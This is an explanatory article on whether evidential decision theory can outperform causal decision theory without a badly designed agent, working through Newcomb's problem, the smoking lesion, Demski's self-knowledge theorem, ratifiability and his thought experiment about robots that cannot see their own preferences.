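# Can evidential decision theory outperform causal decision theory without a badly designed agent?

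## What do the two theories say, and what exactly is claimed?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it is uncertain what will follow from its choice. Most versions assign each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the agent wants it. An act's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability, and the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ over which probabilities to use. EDT uses the probability of an outcome given that the agent performs the act, treating the act as evidence, while CDT counts only what the act would cause.

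For most choices, both readings give the same answer. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She puts her chance of passing at 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't study, she has fun, and passing is worth 5 and failing −2. Studying therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Followers of both theories agree that she should study, because studying is evidence of passing only to the extent that it helps cause it.

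Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ when an act is evidence about something it does not cause. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about which theory is right in such cases. A narrower question is which theory's followers do better, and whether EDT can ever outperform CDT without a badly designed agent. That question goes back to a 2017 comment on an internet forum.

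### Conditioning and intervening

Write U for utility, a for an act, and s for a state of the world that, together with the act, settles everything the agent cares about. A follower of EDT picks the act with the highest value of

E[U | a] = Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states. P(s | a) is the probability of s conditional on a: of all the cases in which the agent does a, the share in which s holds. (It makes sense only if the agent gives a some probability above zero.) A follower of CDT picks the act with the highest value of

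E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(s | do(a)) · U(a, s).

The expression do(a) means that an outside intervention sets the act to a, regardless of what would otherwise have caused the act. If the act has no influence on s, then P(s | do(a)) equals P(s).

A causal graph shows how these can differ. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, and the direct causes of a variable are its parents. Take the story that tobacco companies put about in the 1950s, when the high cancer rates among smokers became widely known. On their account smoking does not cause cancer. A gene causes cancer and also an urge to smoke:

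smoking ← urge ← gene → cancer

The urge is the only direct cause of smoking, and the gene is the only direct cause of cancer. Suppose that half of all people feel the urge, and that 90% of them get cancer, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that one in eight people with the urge don't smoke, and one in eight people without it do. Then seven in eight smokers have the urge, and the cancer rate among smokers is 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8. Only one in eight non-smokers has the urge, so their cancer rate is 1/8 × 0.9 + 7/8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

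In the toy model of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. The utilities are 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for both, and −10 for cancer without smoking. Smoking is therefore worth one unit more than abstaining whether or not the agent gets cancer. But the expected utility conditional on smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and conditional on abstaining it is 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so the EDT agent abstains.

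Intervening on an act means removing every arrow that leads into it and then setting the act directly. Without the arrow from urge to smoking, smoking is not evidence about the urge or, therefore, about the gene, so the probability of cancer stays at the population rate of 0.5 whether or not the agent smokes. Smoking is then worth 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 and abstaining is worth −5, so the CDT agent smokes.

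If they notice the urge before deciding, the EDT agent and the CDT agent both smoke. Among people who feel the urge, 90% get cancer whether they smoke or abstain, since the urge was the only link between the act and the gene. The urge therefore *screens off* smoking from cancer, which means that the act is no further evidence about cancer once the agent knows about the urge. Her expected utility is −8 for smoking and −9 for abstaining, whether she conditions on everything she knows or intervenes. If she notices that she has no urge, the numbers are 0 and −1, so she still smokes. The EDT and CDT agents disagreed earlier only because they didn't know about the urge, which is a parent of the act.

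### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The night before, a predictor examined her brain. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Its predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent wants only money.

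For a follower of EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, the predictor's accuracy only needs to be above 50.05% for one-boxing to have the higher conditional value.

A follower of CDT holds that her choice cannot affect what is already in the opaque box. Let p be her probability that it contains the million. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice pays more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so she may as well take both boxes without the friend's advice. Defenders of one-boxing answer that one-boxers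 nearly always leave with the million, but whether this counts in favour of one-boxing is a separate dispute.

As a graph, the problem looks a lot like the smoking story:

act ← brain state → prediction → contents of the box

If the agent knew the brain state that the predictor examined, and nothing else connected her act with the prediction, then her act would give her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box. An EDT agent would then take both boxes, as a CDT agent does. On this physical picture of Newcomb's problem, the theories disagree because the agent can't see what the predictor saw.

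Less fanciful cases have the same structure. Two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves five years. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever her partner does, so a follower of CDT confesses. But suppose the partner is so like her that she is 80% confident they will make the same choice. She then expects to serve four years conditional on confessing and 2.4 years conditional on staying silent, so a follower of EDT stays silent.

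### Where the claim comes from

The claim about badly designed agents comes from the comments under *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), a post published on 2 July by Abram Demski, who researches the theory of rational agents. In its August newsletter, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, listed the post among the new ones on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (MIRI 2017).

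Demski was looking for a good reason to want CDT at all. In his circle, Newcomb's problem had become a point against CDT, and the smoking problem (usually with a brain lesion in place of the gene) the more popular argument for it. Demski thought the smoking problem was ill-posed. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more often, but if those people follow EDT, nothing in the problem inclines them to smoke. He found one argument for CDT at least plausible. Ideal agents could condition on all the inputs to their decisions, and for them CDT and EDT would recommend the same actions. Imperfect agents often can't, and EDT then leads them to the wrong choice. CDT corrects the error by cutting exactly those connections that the inputs would have screened off if the agent could have seen them. In the smoking graph, a CDT agent who cannot feel her urge cuts the arrow from urge to smoking, and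 so does what she would have done if she could feel it.

Demski constructed a problem in which robots act on their preferences without knowing what those preferences are, and found that CDT does better in it. He conceded that this was "simply a bad agent design", but he did not think it was an unrealistic extrapolation of current AI systems, or a particularly bad model of how little people know about their own values. He wanted an example without an obvious design fault but wrote that he had none, and another participant in the discussion also wanted to find one.

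A commenter on Demski's post then offered one. In a short exchange, the commenter made two claims and, after an objection, a third that weakened the second. The three claims are easy to confuse, but they have very different support.

The first claim is that the "updateless" versions of CDT and EDT never disagree if an agent can inspect its own internal states just before it starts to decide. The reason generalizes the one from the smoking graph. On an appropriate graph, those internal states are the only parents of the decision, so if the agent knows their values, cutting the arrows into the decision changes no probabilities.

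Here, an "updateless" agent follows the policy she would have chosen before she learned anything about her situation. If she chooses her policy before the predictor examines her brain, her choice influences the prediction, so CDT, like EDT, favors a policy of one-boxing. For updateless agents of this kind, the two theories no longer disagree about Newcomb's problem.

The second claim is that the two theories are asymmetric. It rested on an example in which an agent must decide whether to run a costly calculation before a risky mission. According to the commenter, CDT handles the choice correctly, EDT does not, and the agent has no obvious design fault. The commenter could find "no analogous setup where EDT is preferable to CDT".

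Another participant objected to both points. They thought the claim about agreement was plausible but not obvious. An appropriate causal graph need not have the structure the commenter described, they argued, because nobody has a good idea of what such graphs look like when the agent is uncertain about logic, that is, about what her own calculations will yield. On the mission, they replied that the commenter had made EDT sillier than it is. An EDT agent conditions on everything she knows, including the fact that she has not yet done the calculation.

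The commenter still held that CDT and EDT agree, but admitted that the intuition about graphs might be wrong and now allowed two exceptions. The theories could be told apart only with a plausible causal graph that lacked the property in question, or with an agent that had no access to its own internal states, which it seemed reasonable to call badly designed. The commenter conceded that the mission example had mixed up two ways of dividing the process into action and computation, but kept the third and weaker claim that the example was still good for showing roughly "how badly designed an agent needs to be before CDT and EDT become distinct".

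### What follows from what

The claim of agreement cannot support the claim of asymmetry. If the two formulas assign the same number to every act, their followers make the same choices and do equally well (ties aside). So if agreement holds, neither theory can outperform the other without a badly designed agent, provided that a well-designed agent is one with full access and the graph is as the commenter described it.

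Any asymmetry has to come from agents who lack access. For those agents, the commenter had found one example favouring CDT and none favouring EDT, and qualified the claim with "as far as I can tell". The concession about the mission weakens the claim further, since the example mattered because it seemed to show CDT ahead without a design fault. Without it, the only remaining support for CDT is Demski's robots, whose design Demski had called bad from the start.

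Here, one theory *outperforms* the other if its followers earn more on average, by their own utility, than the other theory's followers do when facing the same problem. In Newcomb's problem, ordinary EDT agents average $990,000 and ordinary CDT agents average $11,000, which looks very much like the setup that the commenter could not find. One could exclude this case by comparing only updateless agents, as the commenter did when stating the claim of agreement. One could also argue, as Demski suggested in the post, that the ordinary causal picture of Newcomb's problem is wrong, and that with the right causal structure CDT might always do at least as well as EDT. Either approach changes the meaning of "CDT", which most philosophers use for a rule that still takes both boxes.

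*Badly designed* is harder to define. If it means only "without access to the states that determine its decision", then the claim that EDT and CDT differ only for badly designed agents restates the claim of agreement and depends entirely on the assumption about graphs. If it means that a competent designer would have avoided the fault, someone has to show that full access is possible. The commenter's remark that the label seemed reasonable is a judgement about design, which a theorem about probabilities can't settle.

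A clean counterexample to the asymmetry would be a problem in which EDT agents earn more than CDT agents, the causal structure is not in doubt, and choosing a policy early does not help the CDT agents. The comments under Demski's post contain a candidate, which uses his robots with different payoffs.

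## When must the two theories give the same advice?

If every act in a problem has the same value under EDT as under CDT, the problem can't favour either theory. A short proof shows that the values must match in one large class of problems.

### Seeing every cause of the act

Write Z for the parents of the act and z for the values that the agent observes them to have. A causal graph gives the probability of a complete course of events as a product with one factor for each variable, namely the probability of its value given the values of its parents. Intervening to set the act to a deletes one factor, P(a | z), and leaves the others as they were. Hence

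P(s, z | do(a)) = P(s, z, a) / P(a | z).

Setting the act has no influence on the act's own causes, so P(z | do(a)) = P(z). Dividing the first equation by P(z) gives

P(s | do(a), z) = P(s, z, a) / (P(a | z) · P(z)) = P(s | a, z).

So each state has the same probability in both formulas, and once the agent knows z, E[U | a] equals E[U | do(a)] for every act. Anything else she has observed makes no difference, as long as her act doesn't influence it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) likewise says that the theories differ only in how the act changes the agent's belief about a hidden state.

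In a version of Newcomb's problem by Viger, Hefer and Viger, the agent knows what the prediction is based on. On a game show, a predictor with a 99% success rate asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and she is. Her classmates have just scoffed at another contestant for taking one box. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that she can work out what the predictor did before she chooses. Nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty. Her choice would give her no further evidence about what is in the box, so she takes both boxes whether she follows EDT or CDT.

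The proof divides by P(a | z), so it fails when that probability is zero. Suppose the causes of an act settle it completely and the agent sees them all. She can then work out what she will do, so every other act has probability zero and EDT leaves its value undefined. CDT can still evaluate those acts, because an intervention can set an act that would never otherwise happen. The proof also assumes that the agent can inspect every direct cause of her choice, which hardly anyone can do.

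### Demski's theorem

In October 2017, four months after the post about the robots, Demski published a proof that assumes much less. The agent only has to know how likely she is to take each act; she doesn't have to see every cause of her choice.

Suppose she picks a mixed strategy, say "one-box with probability 0.3", and then draws her act at random with those probabilities. Call the strategy D and the act A:

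hidden causes → D → A

The hidden causes may include the agent's character, her upbringing, or the brain state that a predictor scanned. Demski made three assumptions about such an agent.

*Exploration* means that every strategy gives every act at least some small probability ε. Only EDT needs exploration, which prevents the division by zero.

Demski's form of *ratifiability* requires that the agent knows D when she evaluates her acts, and that D still looks right to her given that knowledge. She might know D from reading her own source code or from having been in similar situations often enough. Or her decision rule might search for a strategy that still looks right once she knows it.

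*Implementability* means that D is the only parent of A. Nothing else affects the random draw or shares a cause with it. Other things may depend on the draw, but only as its effects.

Under either theory, a strategy may give an act more than the minimum probability ε only if no other act has a higher expected utility by that theory. According to Theorem 1, EDT and CDT then allow the same strategies.

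The proof is the same as the earlier one, with D in place of Z. Exploration keeps P(a | d) above zero, so E[U | a, d] is defined for each act. Because D is the act's only parent and the agent knows that D = d, E[U | a, d] equals E[U | do(a), d]. The two agents therefore rank the acts identically and accept the same strategies. If they accept several strategies, the theorem doesn't determine which one an agent ends up with.

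The argument depends heavily on the agents choosing strategies but comparing the values of acts. An agent who compared strategies directly would have to ask what would be true if D had some other value, and then the hidden causes of D would matter again. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, it is very good news to learn that one's strategy is to one-box. Demski replied that an agent who is certain of D can't condition on any other strategy, because she gives it probability zero, but admitted that this reasoning was too quick. A commenter raised the related objection that if the agent thinks of picking her act as settling D, her pick is excellent evidence about D, and through D about the hidden causes, so she is back to ordinary EDT. This is probably the weakest point in the argument, because the theorem covers an agent who already knows her own strategy, and it isn't obvious that someone who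 is still deciding knows hers.

### Nearly knowing one's strategy

Demski also gave a version for agents who are unsure which strategy they will use. Every strategy the agent takes seriously must give each act nearly the same probability as her true strategy does, meaning that the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by at most a small amount δ. She then learns only a little about D from her act, because no candidate strategy makes the act much more likely than another does. As δ shrinks, so does the difference between the values that EDT and CDT assign.

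The stakes determine how small δ must be. With Newcomb's prizes, an EDT agent one-boxes whenever the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. Uncertainty of size δ allows these two probabilities to differ by up to about δ. So the argument guarantees that the agent takes both boxes only if she knows her own probabilities to within about 0.001.

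In this version, each agent picks her strategy by a fixed rule that varies continuously with her beliefs, and Demski could drop the exploration assumption. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that each rule has at least one stable strategy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the EDT agent's stable strategy is close to the CDT agent's, though one can construct rules for which it is.

Demski gives a version without mixed strategies, which addresses the objections that implementability tacitly brings causal thinking into EDT and that real agents don't draw lots. In this version, D is the agent's belief about what she will do, and that belief determines the act. Her uncertainty about her own move replaces the random draw. Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob, who predicts her fairly well. If she grows confident that she will play rock, she expects Bob to play paper, so she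 leans towards scissors, and so on until time runs out.

This version assumes that she has approximate self-knowledge and that the link between her belief and its causes is continuous. If the predictor's behaviour instead flipped at exactly the belief at which her act flips, her act would reveal what the predictor did, however small her uncertainty about herself.

### Newcomb's problem for an agent who knows herself

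Neal illustrates the effect of this self-knowledge with an example in which half of the people who face Newcomb's problem one-box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly but can't foresee anyone's random draw, so he fills the opaque box only for the first group. His predictions are right 80% of the time.

An EDT agent who doesn't know her group values one-boxing at 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000 and two-boxing at 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000, so she takes one box. If she knows that she belongs to the first group, the million is there whichever way her draw falls, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 while one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. If she knows that she belongs to the second group, the box is certainly empty, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 while one-boxing is worth nothing.

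So under Demski's assumptions, one-boxing can't be a stable strategy. Suppose the predictor sees D without error and fills the box if D makes one-boxing more likely than not, and let ε be 0.01. An agent who knew she was 99% likely to one-box would know the million was there, see that two-boxing paid $1,000 more, and drop the strategy. The only stable strategy is to two-box with probability 0.99. The predictor sees this and leaves the box empty, so EDT and CDT agents both average 0.99 × $1,000 = $990. EDT agents without this self-knowledge averaged $990,000 against the standard problem's 99%-accurate predictor.

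The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner who knows her own strategy also knows her copy's. If the two then make separate random draws, her act gives no further evidence about what the copy does. Both prisoners confess and serve five years each, when they would have served one if both had stayed silent.

Self-knowledge therefore removes EDT's advantage by making EDT agents do as badly as CDT agents already did. A defender of EDT can reasonably object that self-knowledge also changes the problem. One of Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem is that nothing the participant knows should alter how accurate she takes the prediction to be, given her act. An agent who knows her own strategy violates this condition.

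### When the predictor sees the draw

If the predictor also foresees the random draw, implementability fails, because the prediction then depends on the draw, which is a second cause of the act. Knowing D no longer screens off the act from the contents of the box. Even an agent who knows that she is 99% likely to one-box will find the box empty if her draw comes out as "take both".

An EDT agent now values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000, and one-boxing is stable. With ε still at 0.01, she averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A CDT agent who draws the graph in the usual physical way still two-boxes whenever she isn't exploring. She averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and $10,000 of that comes from the rare occasions when exploration makes her take one box.

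The same gap in the theorem also allows XOR blackmail, a problem where EDT agents do badly. An honest predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money only if her house is infested and she will refuse to pay, or if it isn't infested and she will pay. Once the letter has arrived, refusing would prove that the house is infested, so an EDT agent pays. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) points out that she pays even if she has perfect self-knowledge, and even if she already knows she will pay. She refuses only if her probability of paying is exactly zero, which exploration rules out.

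After a discussion of this problem, Demski wrote in a note added to the proof that the framework couldn't express the problem and that it looked like a counterexample in spirit. Demski also became less optimistic about the broader conclusion that introspection leaves only one notion of "what would happen if I did this". The theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover predictors who respond to the act the agent will actually perform.

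### Tickles

Demski presented the proofs as versions of an older idea, the tickle defence of EDT. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) illustrates the defence with an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Since she can already tell from the tickle whether the million is there, her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

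Few people feel such a tickle in their fingers, but in the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a thoughtful agent always has a substitute, the "metatickle", which is her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that if her act and the prediction have a common cause, it can only move a rational agent by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. He also assumed that she believes this about herself and knows what her beliefs and desires are. Her beliefs and desires then screen off her act from the common cause. In a passage that *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes, Eells wrote that for an agent who monitors her deliberation in this way, "evidential decision theory will deliver correct prescriptions", where "correct" meant two-boxing.

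In Demski's graph, D plays the same role as the metatickle. Eells's assumption that the common cause affects the act only through beliefs and desires corresponds to implementability. A cause that affected the act by some other route would remain correlated with the act even given the metatickle, just as a forecast of the random draw remains correlated with the act given D.

The two theories may give even ideal agents different advice. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, found it plausible that agents attentive to their metatickles would never face an ordinary Newcomb problem in which the theories conflict. But he argued that the theories would still lead such agents to act differently in some problems where neither act is better in every state of the world.

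### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey, who had developed EDT in its modern form, was himself uneasy about one-boxing. His remedy was to choose for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen", in words that Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, quotes. An act a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s) ≥ Σ P(s | a) · U(b, s).

Both sides use the probabilities the agent would have after learning that she was going to do a. In Newcomb's problem with a 99%-accurate predictor, an agent who learns that she will one-box expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $991,000 from two-boxing, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If she learns that she will two-box, she expects $11,000 from two-boxing and $10,000 from one-boxing, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

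Jeffrey meant ratifiability as a correction to EDT, but the formula looks a lot like CDT. The agent updates on her choice once and then holds the state of the world fixed while she compares acts. Brian Skyrms showed that, on a reasonable reading, an act is ratifiable exactly when a CDT agent would still choose it after learning that she was going to select it.

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, therefore made ratifiability a requirement on CDT. Some problems have no ratifiable act unless the agent may randomise, and Harper's main example is Death in Damascus. Death, an excellent predictor, waits for the agent either in Damascus, where she is, or in Aleppo. Meeting him is worth −100 and escaping him 0. Deciding to stay gives her evidence that Death is in Damascus, which makes leaving look better, and deciding to leave likewise makes staying look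 better. Tossing a fair coin is stable and worth −50, but only if Death can foresee which mixture she picks and not how the coin lands. Harper states this assumption explicitly, and it is the same as Demski's implementability assumption from three decades later.

Self-knowledge helps the EDT agent in this problem, although it hurts her in Newcomb's problem. Suppose staying in Damascus is worth an extra 5 because she can visit her mother. An EDT agent who compares only the two cities expects about −95 from staying and −100 from leaving, so she stays and almost certainly dies. Staying or leaving with equal probability is worth −47.5. An EDT agent who satisfied Demski's assumptions would do equally well, because she would know her strategy and see that staying for certain was a mistake.

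Agreement about which strategies are stable matters little if no stable strategy exists. Halpern proved that a ratifiable act always exists if two conditions hold. Randomising must carry no penalty, and the agent's beliefs given a mixture must be the weighted average of her beliefs given each act in it. To show that the second condition matters, Halpern imagines a predictor who hides $1,000 in a red box or a blue one, always in the box that he expects the agent to leave. If he expects her to randomise, he puts the money in the red box. If she settles on any mixture, she will therefore prefer to choose red for certain. But if she settles on red, he will have put the money in the blue box, and if she settles on blue, he will have put it in the red, so none of her options is ratifiable.

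### Can deliberation produce the self-knowledge?

Eells and Jeffrey described the agent at the end of her deliberation, when she knows her own mind. According to Huttegger's reconstruction, Skyrms doubted that an EDT agent would reach that point.

In Skyrms's model, the agent starts out unsure of what she will do and shifts her probability towards whichever act has the higher conditional value. As she grows more certain of her choice, her act becomes weaker evidence about the million, and the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and given two-boxing shrinks towards zero. If the gap is 0.8 when she thinks the two acts equally likely, one-boxing has the higher value, so her probability of one-boxing rises. Once the gap has fallen to 0.001, the two acts have equal value and she stops. If the gap is proportional to the product of her two choice probabilities, she stops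 when she is about 99.97% sure that she will one-box. In Skyrms's words, she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She reaches two-boxing only if she was almost certain of it at the start.

Demski's theorem rules out this stopping point by assuming that the agent knows her exact strategy. Such an agent sees no gap, even if her strategy is to one-box with 99.97% probability. Skyrms's agent still sees a small gap, which is enough to keep her at that point.

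Eells replied with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide. Huttegger objects that this amounts to a new decision theory, since impatience is not part of EDT. He instead changes Skyrms's assumption that the correlation fades as the agent becomes certain of her act. In his model, it fades because she is learning about her own inclinations, whether or not she is close to a decision. The two conditional probabilities move towards each other, and once they are equal they stay equal. The agent may at first drift towards one-boxing, as before, but the gap between the probabilities keeps closing while she deliberates. When it falls below 0.001, she starts moving towards two-boxing. In the simple version of the model, she ends up two-boxing from practically every starting point.

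This answers Skyrms, but largely by assuming what Eells wanted. If deliberation removes the correlation between act and prediction, an EDT agent two-boxes. Whether it does depends on the agent and the predictor, and no amount of deliberation would remove a correlation with a draw that hasn't happened yet. Huttegger calls the proposal modest and allows that the two theories can still conflict, though only for agents who expect not to be fully effective in carrying out their choices. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) has since extended the framework.

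### Redrawing the causal graph

The theorem brings EDT into line with CDT. Demski also tried to bring CDT into line with EDT in cases where the predictor foresees the draw. An agent who knows her own strategy already has all the information about her act that its past causes could give her. Demski therefore proposed that if learning of some event would still change the probability she gives to her act, she must treat that event as an effect of the act. Demski called this rule the Law of Logical Causality.

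In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who foresees everything, the law makes the prediction an effect of the act. The CDT agent's causal graph now has an arrow from her choice to the contents of the box, so she takes one box and gets the million, as the EDT agent does. Likewise, if Death can foresee the coin toss, his whereabouts become an effect of the agent's choice, and she stops tossing coins to escape him. An ordinary predictor sees only the agent's strategy, so his prediction remains causally prior to her act, and a CDT agent still takes both boxes.

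With the law in place, the gap between $990,010 and $10,990 is no longer a case of EDT outperforming CDT. But the predictor filled the box last night, and most defenders of CDT would deny that anything the agent does today causes its contents. They could say that Demski had kept their theory's name but abandoned its purpose. The law also has odd results outside Newcomb's problem. A commenter asked about a case in which an agent's act is evidence about whether the axioms of arithmetic are consistent. The law seems to imply that the act affects whether they are consistent, and Demski agreed that this appeared to lead the agent into trouble.

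That case is an example of how hard it is to draw causal graphs for agents who are uncertain about logic, a difficulty raised in the comments under *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. If a predictor simulates the agent, people often add a node for her abstract algorithm, with arrows to her act and to the simulation. But an algorithm's output isn't an event with a date, and it is unclear what its parents in the graph would be or what intervening on it would mean. It is also unclear whether an agent can know the output before she finishes computing it.

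The commenter who made the original claim thought that arrows should run only from an input x to a result f(x), where f might be the decision procedure itself. The short proof applies to such a graph. The algebra holds on any causal graph, but it doesn't determine which variables are the act's parents, and that is what is disputed when an agent may be facing a simulation of herself.

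## What happens when an agent does not know its own preferences?

The smoking story is better known as the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion takes the place of the gene. *Functional Decision Theory* credits the problem to Skyrms (1980) and uses the same stakes as Newcomb's problem, with smoking worth the equivalent of $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer worth the equivalent of $1,000,000. An EDT agent who doesn't know whether she has the lesion abstains, which loses her the $1,000. Opinion is split on Newcomb's problem, but according to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, almost everyone agrees that abstaining is the wrong advice here.

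### Why the classic problem is hard to state

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski called the problem ill-posed. Suppose that everyone who faces it follows EDT, holds the same beliefs and enjoys smoking equally. They all reach the same answer. Whether that answer is to smoke or to abstain, people with the lesion smoke as often as people without it, so smoking is no evidence of the lesion and nobody has a reason to abstain. The correlation has to come from people who choose differently, and an EDT agent who knows how she chooses has little reason to apply their statistics to herself.

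Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reaches the same conclusion using equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes. In this model, what a follower of EDT or CDT does depends only on her theory and her beliefs. The lesion is supposed to cause smoking, so if it doesn't affect people's theories or beliefs, some people must follow neither EDT nor CDT. A forum post, *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, adds a dilemma. If the lesion doesn't affect people's reasoning, a reasoned decision to smoke is no evidence of cancer, even though smoking in general is. If the lesion does interfere with reasoning, some strategies may not be available to the agent, and the question of what she should do is no longer well defined.

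One repair is to suppose that the lesion causes smoking by producing a craving for cigarettes, but then the tickle defence applies, and an EDT agent who notices her craving will smoke.

Neal also tries a version in which the lesion affects which decision rule people use. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, had dismissed this as absurd because a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT agree for those people, so the lesion can't be working through their choice of theory. Neal answers with a story in which everyone has heard of the correlation. People once believed, wrongly, that smoking and cancer had a non-causal correlation. Everyone wanted to smoke, though much less than they wanted to avoid cancer, and only some people smoked. Researchers then found that the correlation was real, and a randomized trial showed that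 smoking did not cause the cancer. Interviews revealed no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and non-smokers. The remaining explanation is that the lesion inclines people towards a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking.

Eells would have objected that no lesion can change which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this is true only if nobody is mistaken about decision theory, and that the long debate over Newcomb's problem shows that many people are.

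In Neal's version no craving sets the groups apart, so the EDT agent abstains and the CDT agent smokes. Suppose seven in eight CDT followers have the lesion and one in eight EDT followers do. With the cancer rates and utilities of the earlier smoking example, the CDT followers average −7 and the EDT followers −2. This does little to support EDT, because far more of the CDT followers had the lesion to begin with. Every CDT follower would have been one unit worse off if she had abstained. She can answer Neal's question, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?", by saying that she has the lesion through no fault of her own.

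Sjölander's way of scoring theories avoids this problem. A theory's score is the average utility that would result if a policymaker could make the whole population follow it. Making people follow CDT doesn't give them the lesion, so if half of them have it, CDT scores −4 and EDT scores −5, provided that the EDT followers keep believing the old statistics. A fair comparison needs the same mix of people under both theories, as in Demski's repaired problem.

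### Robots that can't see what they want

Each of Demski's robots has a world-model and a decision module. The world-model holds all the robot's beliefs, including beliefs about causes if the robot follows CDT. The decision module combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to calculate the value of each act. The world-model has no information about the utility function and no access to the decision module's calculations. The robot therefore has no tickle to notice and can learn about its preferences only from its acts.

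Half the robots are smoke-lovers, who value smoking at +10. The others are indifferent to smoking itself but value it at −1 because of the expense. All of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. Each robot knows all this except its own type.

| | Smokes, dies | Smokes, survives | Abstains, dies | Abstains, survives |
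|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover's utility | −90 | +10 | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot's utility | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

No smoke-lover survives, but one that doesn't know its type still considers survival possible. It values survival using its own utility function, the only one its decision module has.

A CDT smoke-lover can't change its type, so it puts its probability of dying at 0.5 whatever it does. Smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining is worth −50, so it smokes. The hunter destroys it, and its payoff is −90.

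An EDT smoke-lover has to consider what smoking would reveal about its type. Suppose that all robots explore, so the other robots, which never want to smoke, still smoke at the minimum rate ε. If the smoke-lovers also smoked only at that rate, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type, and they would prefer smoking (worth −40) to abstaining (worth −50), as the CDT robots do. If they nearly always smoked, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence that a robot was about to die. With ε at 0.01, smoking would then be worth −89 and abstaining −1, so they would stop.

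The equilibrium lies between these extremes, at the rate where a smoke-lover is indifferent. Smoking is worth an extra 10 and death is worth −100, so a smoke-lover is indifferent when smoking raises the probability of death by exactly 0.1. If smoke-lovers smoke at the rate kε and there are equal numbers of each type, a robot that smokes is a smoke-lover with probability k/(k + 1), and a robot that abstains is one with probability close to 0.5. Setting k/(k + 1) equal to 0.6 gives k = 1.5, and both acts are then worth about −50. To explain how robots could settle on such a precise rate, Demski imagines a very small amount of noise in their calculations.

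EDT smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time when ε is 0.01. They abstain so they won't learn that they are smoke-lovers, but the hunter destroys them anyway. They get about −100, while CDT smoke-lovers get about −90. The other robots abstain under both theories and lose almost nothing.

A commenter worked out the equilibrium for any proportion n of smoke-lovers. A robot that smokes is then a smoke-lover with probability kn/(kn + 1 − n), and a robot that abstains is one with probability close to n. Setting the difference to 0.1 and solving for k gives

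k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²), for n below 0.9.

If 80% of the robots are smoke-lovers, for example, k is 2.25. Above 90% smoking can't raise the probability of death by a full 0.1 unless abstaining is good news, so the smoke-lovers have to smoke at a substantial rate

p = 10 − 9/n.

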